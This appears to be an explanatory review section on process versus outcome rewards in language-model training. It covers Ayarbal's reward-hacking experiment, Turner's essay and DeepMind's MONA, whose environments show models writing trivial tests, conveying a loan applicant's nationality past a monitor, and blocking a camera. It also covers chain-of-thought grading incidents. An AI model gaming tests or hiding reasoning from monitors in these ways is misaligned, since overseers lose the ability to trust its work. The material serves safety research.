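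Li and colleagues then used the copy trained by reinforcement learning as the student. When its own earlier version was the teacher, the student lost everything it had learned from reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, it fell to almost the same level, although that teacher scored higher than the student. They conclude that distillation passes on a way of reasoning, whatever the teacher's test score. A teacher must offer something new, and its way of reasoning must be close enough to the student's for the student to learn it.

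The larger teacher did tend to score correct answers higher than wrong ones. When Li and colleagues averaged its token scores over each answer, a random correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the teacher that helped. They suspect that the larger teacher's scores for different tokens pulled the student in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

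Teachers also become less reliable on text they would not have written. Li and colleagues took student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Part of the decline may reflect how little of the answer was left to change.

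Training worked best with limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens per answer. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable late in the run. At 15,000, the student's uncertainty first rose at the end of its answers, and the rise then spread toward the beginning. Feedback was least reliable on the tokens nearest the final answer, even though every token received it. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose episodes are often much longer.

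A teacher can also be wrong. Suppose the teacher in the word problem chooses the flawed method with probability 0.7. At the start of training, the teacher's average credit for the sound method is −0.42 relative to the average over both methods, while GRPO's is +0.8. If training adds GRPO's credit, weighted by α, to the teacher's, the sound method becomes more likely only when α is greater than about 0.53.

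Outcome rewards can also let the student improve beyond its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5, the successor to MiMo-V2-Flash, adds them for this purpose. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead uses the change that reinforcement learning made to a small model as the signal. The student learns the direction of that change without having to copy the small model's overall behaviour.

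## How step-level rewards change what models write and do, 2022 to 2026

Two policies with the same success rate can reason and act differently, so the choice between rewarding steps and rewarding results affects more than test scores. Some researchers favoured step-level feedback for this reason before it had shown a clear gain in accuracy. They expected a model trained only on results to eventually learn to make its results look good.

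### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case in 2022 for Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant. They described a spectrum from outcome-based systems, in which training adjusts every part to improve the final result, to process-based systems, which consist of steps that people understand, each with its own supervision. They compared process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

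The first argument for judging steps is that some tasks have no usable outcome. Nobody can train a model on the effects of a vaccine 30 years from now, but a person can check whether a literature review found the relevant studies and discarded the biased ones. The outcome comes too late to serve as a reward, so judgement of the steps is the only feedback available.

The other argument is about safety. Any measure of results will give high scores to some outcomes that only look good. If a capable system can raise its score more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task, training will eventually favour tampering or corruption. Training a part only to do its own job well is less likely to encourage such behaviour.

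Stuhlmüller and Byun accepted that training the whole system on the final result almost always does better on any single measure, and that it gradually destroys the separate meaning of the parts. They hoped a process-based system could resist this by rejecting changes that make its parts harder to understand. One reader doubted that operators would keep that safeguard under pressure for better results. Another answered that operators must also worry about how a system optimised only for results will behave in unfamiliar situations. A further reply to Ought suggested that people might make better use of their limited supervision time by specifying the outcome more carefully.

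DeepSeek-R1 later supported doubts about step-level rewards on tasks where a program can check the answer. The safety argument for these rewards also has a gap, because policies can exploit step scores too, and policies trained on them learned to write empty steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A reward for an intermediate step is usually the second kind, and a policy can keep pursuing that step after it stops helping to reach the goal.

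### What a reward strengthens

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputed the safety argument's assumption that training on a measure produces a system that aims to raise it. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that an agent doesn't adopt reward as its goal merely because it was trained with reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

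The policy gradient formula supports part of this, since it makes past actions more or less likely without requiring the agent to represent the reward. But if computations that predict and pursue reward also lead to reward, training strengthens them too. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

Critics reply that language models now exploit faulty tests, which looks like pursuit of reward. This evidence is ambiguous because a habit strengthened by earlier rewards could produce the same behaviour. A better experiment would offer the model Turner's choice in situations unlike those in its training.

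### Correct answers that spread unwanted reasoning

Turner's argument implies that a model could learn bad habits from good answers if it reached them through bad reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), mentored by Turner, tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and programming problems whose test cases included a wrong one. To pass every test, a program had to make an exception for the wrong case, which they counted as a hack.

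1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add special exceptions. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model checked the answers, and the researchers inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that it had missed.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the 146 remaining examples, but removed the instruction to pass the tests at any cost.

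After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same honest answers made the model hack less often.

The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. The model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning texts, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one text, it considered writing a workaround for the wrong tests and then wrote correct code. Such thoughts are a response to the instruction when it is in the prompt, but when it is absent, the model learns to raise them unprompted.

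Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on these examples. GPT-4o hacked more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before, hacked less. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. One reader suggested that the honest answers reduce hacking while the reasoning increases it, in which case the honest answers would matter more in a model that already thinks about hacking. The effect transfers between models, so it doesn't depend entirely on hidden features that only the model that wrote the text can pick up.

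The experiment covered only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly. They don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

The training was also imitation learning, which makes everything in the selected answers more likely. In GRPO, a remark about the tests that appeared equally often in successes and failures would get no credit on average. Reinforcement learning on perfect labels might therefore spread such remarks much less, unless they appear more often in successes. Kim and colleagues had found a similar effect of imitation in mathematics, where training on correct answers written with the solution in the prompt made a model reason with unjustified confidence.

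One reader of the experiment noted that Turner's argument combines two claims, namely that training strengthens the written line of reasoning and that it strengthens the internal computation that produced the text. These results support the first claim. The second may not hold, because the gradient makes the same words more likely through whatever change to the weights does so most easily, and that change may strengthen a different computation.

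### How feedback on an answer reaches the reasoning

In ordinary policy gradient training, chain-of-thought tokens share credit for the answer that follows them. A developer could prevent this by updating the model only on the answer tokens, but the reasoning could still change because the same weights produce both.

Suppose training makes one small update of size η for an answer token y with advantage A. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a reasoning token z changes by

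$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(z) \approx \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where each probability depends on the text before that token. The product of the two gradients is zero only if the weight changes that favour y neither help nor hinder z. If the same weights make both the answers and the reasoning sound confident, for example, rewarding confident answers will also make the reasoning more confident. The formula gives no general rule for the size or direction of the effect, so developers have to measure it.

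### MONA: approval in place of later reward

Stuhlmüller and Byun had suggested training a business adviser on decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor in advance, rather than on decisions that later prove profitable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned this idea into a reinforcement learning method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

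The method targets multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and neither is enough alone. An agent might first weaken a test and later pass it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing flows back to the step that weakened the test. MONA trains each step to maximise only

$$r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval of an overseer, who judges how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The discount factor is zero, so no later reward affects the step. Thinking Machines Lab's distillation has the same form, with a teacher's probabilities in place of approval.

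Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program to pass them. A grader checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough. The figures below are invented, and the policy chooses each kind of test half the time.

| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
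| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 0 |

The agent learns to write trivial tests under ordinary training. MONA doesn't penalise these tests, because the grader can't detect the problem, but it also gives the agent no incentive to prefer them.

Potential-based shaping wouldn't protect against reward hacking in this way, because a hack that earns the highest return before shaping still does afterwards. MONA protects against such hacks by removing the later reward, and approval supplies the foresight the agent would otherwise lack.

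Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence its current and later states and rewards, as well as the current approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence only its current state, its immediate reward and the current approval. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

### Three test environments

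The first environment resembles the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a solution. A language model graded the tests for validity and correctness, and the solution received a higher reward for passing more of them. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the solution's reward also counted towards the tests.

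With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output, and then to write code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on those tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement through training, and they believe this prompt affected what the model explored.

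In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any discussion of nationality in the rewritten text.

The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's performance stayed about the same after this change, and it scored roughly as well as possible without using nationality.

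These results depended on whether reward from the later decision could reach the earlier text. The monitor had little influence on them. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model trained in the ordinary way still conveyed nationality without naming it. They think the model already tended not to mention it before training.

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode is supposed to end after one box, but it ends only if the camera detects the box going in. An agent can block the camera with one box and eventually push both into the hole. The second box adds 1 point, so blocking the camera increases the total reward unless it takes at least 100 extra steps.

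Here Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps the agent took into account. They based approval on the values of a policy that did the task as intended. An agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, while an agent with a long horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera. A fixed horizon removes all reward beyond it, whereas a discount between 0 and 1 only reduces that reward, so a large later reward can still influence the agent.

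### What approval may depend on

Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude several automatic ways of scoring steps, including Math-Shepherd's use of sampled continuations. To test this restriction in the loan environment, they let a frozen copy of the model finish the episode and used the resulting reward as approval for the rewritten text. The hack returned because the agent soon learned to write text that led the frozen model to use nationality.

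They compare several sources of approval, here in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of approval | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value the overseer can't see |
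| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May forecast that a hack will earn a high reward |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

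They think the second option will often be right, because people can judge many plans they couldn't have devised. The prediction market shows why more information isn't always better. If traders noticed that the rewritten text revealed nationality, they would correctly forecast a high reward and so encourage the hack. Their forecast would be informative about the measured reward, but the overseer needs to know whether the plan serves the intended goal.

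### The cost in capability

An agent trained with MONA earns less measured reward than one trained to maximise the whole return, almost by definition. This was no real loss in the programming environment, where the extra reward came from weak tests, but it would be a loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Leading players first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

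MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming environment, a model could write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected output. In conversation, it could tell users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but a very capable agent might be able to do serious harm even in a short step. MONA removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning, and a model may have learned to plan hacks from other training.

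MONA's developers consider the method probably unnecessary for current systems and designed it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate. Their evidence comes from two environments with two steps each and a small grid, so it is unknown how much capability an agent trained with MONA would lose on a long, realistic task.

### Whether to grade the chain of thought

Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to supervise reasoning directly. Several developers now try to avoid basing rewards on a model's chain of thought, because they read it to check for misbehaviour. Penalising unwanted reasoning can make the chain of thought less revealing without stopping the misbehaviour.

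OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its initial guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They also recommend penalising attempts to exploit the test environment. A developer can follow both guidelines by having the grader judge the model's actions and not its reasoning. A process reward model that scores the chain of thought during training would break the first guideline.

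Keeping to such a policy has proved difficult. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT) in some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

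Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's report that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after discovering the earlier error.

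DeepSeek, by contrast, rewarded R1 for using the intended language, which put its chain of thought under direct training pressure. The MONA paper, by Google DeepMind researchers, advises against combining a monitor-like reward with training on the full return unless the developer is willing to tolerate hidden reasoning. This advice is not a stated company policy.

Even if graders never see the chain of thought, feedback on answers and actions still affects it, so a developer also needs to check whether the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations, run during training and before deployment, that measure how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several developers before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder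 to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.
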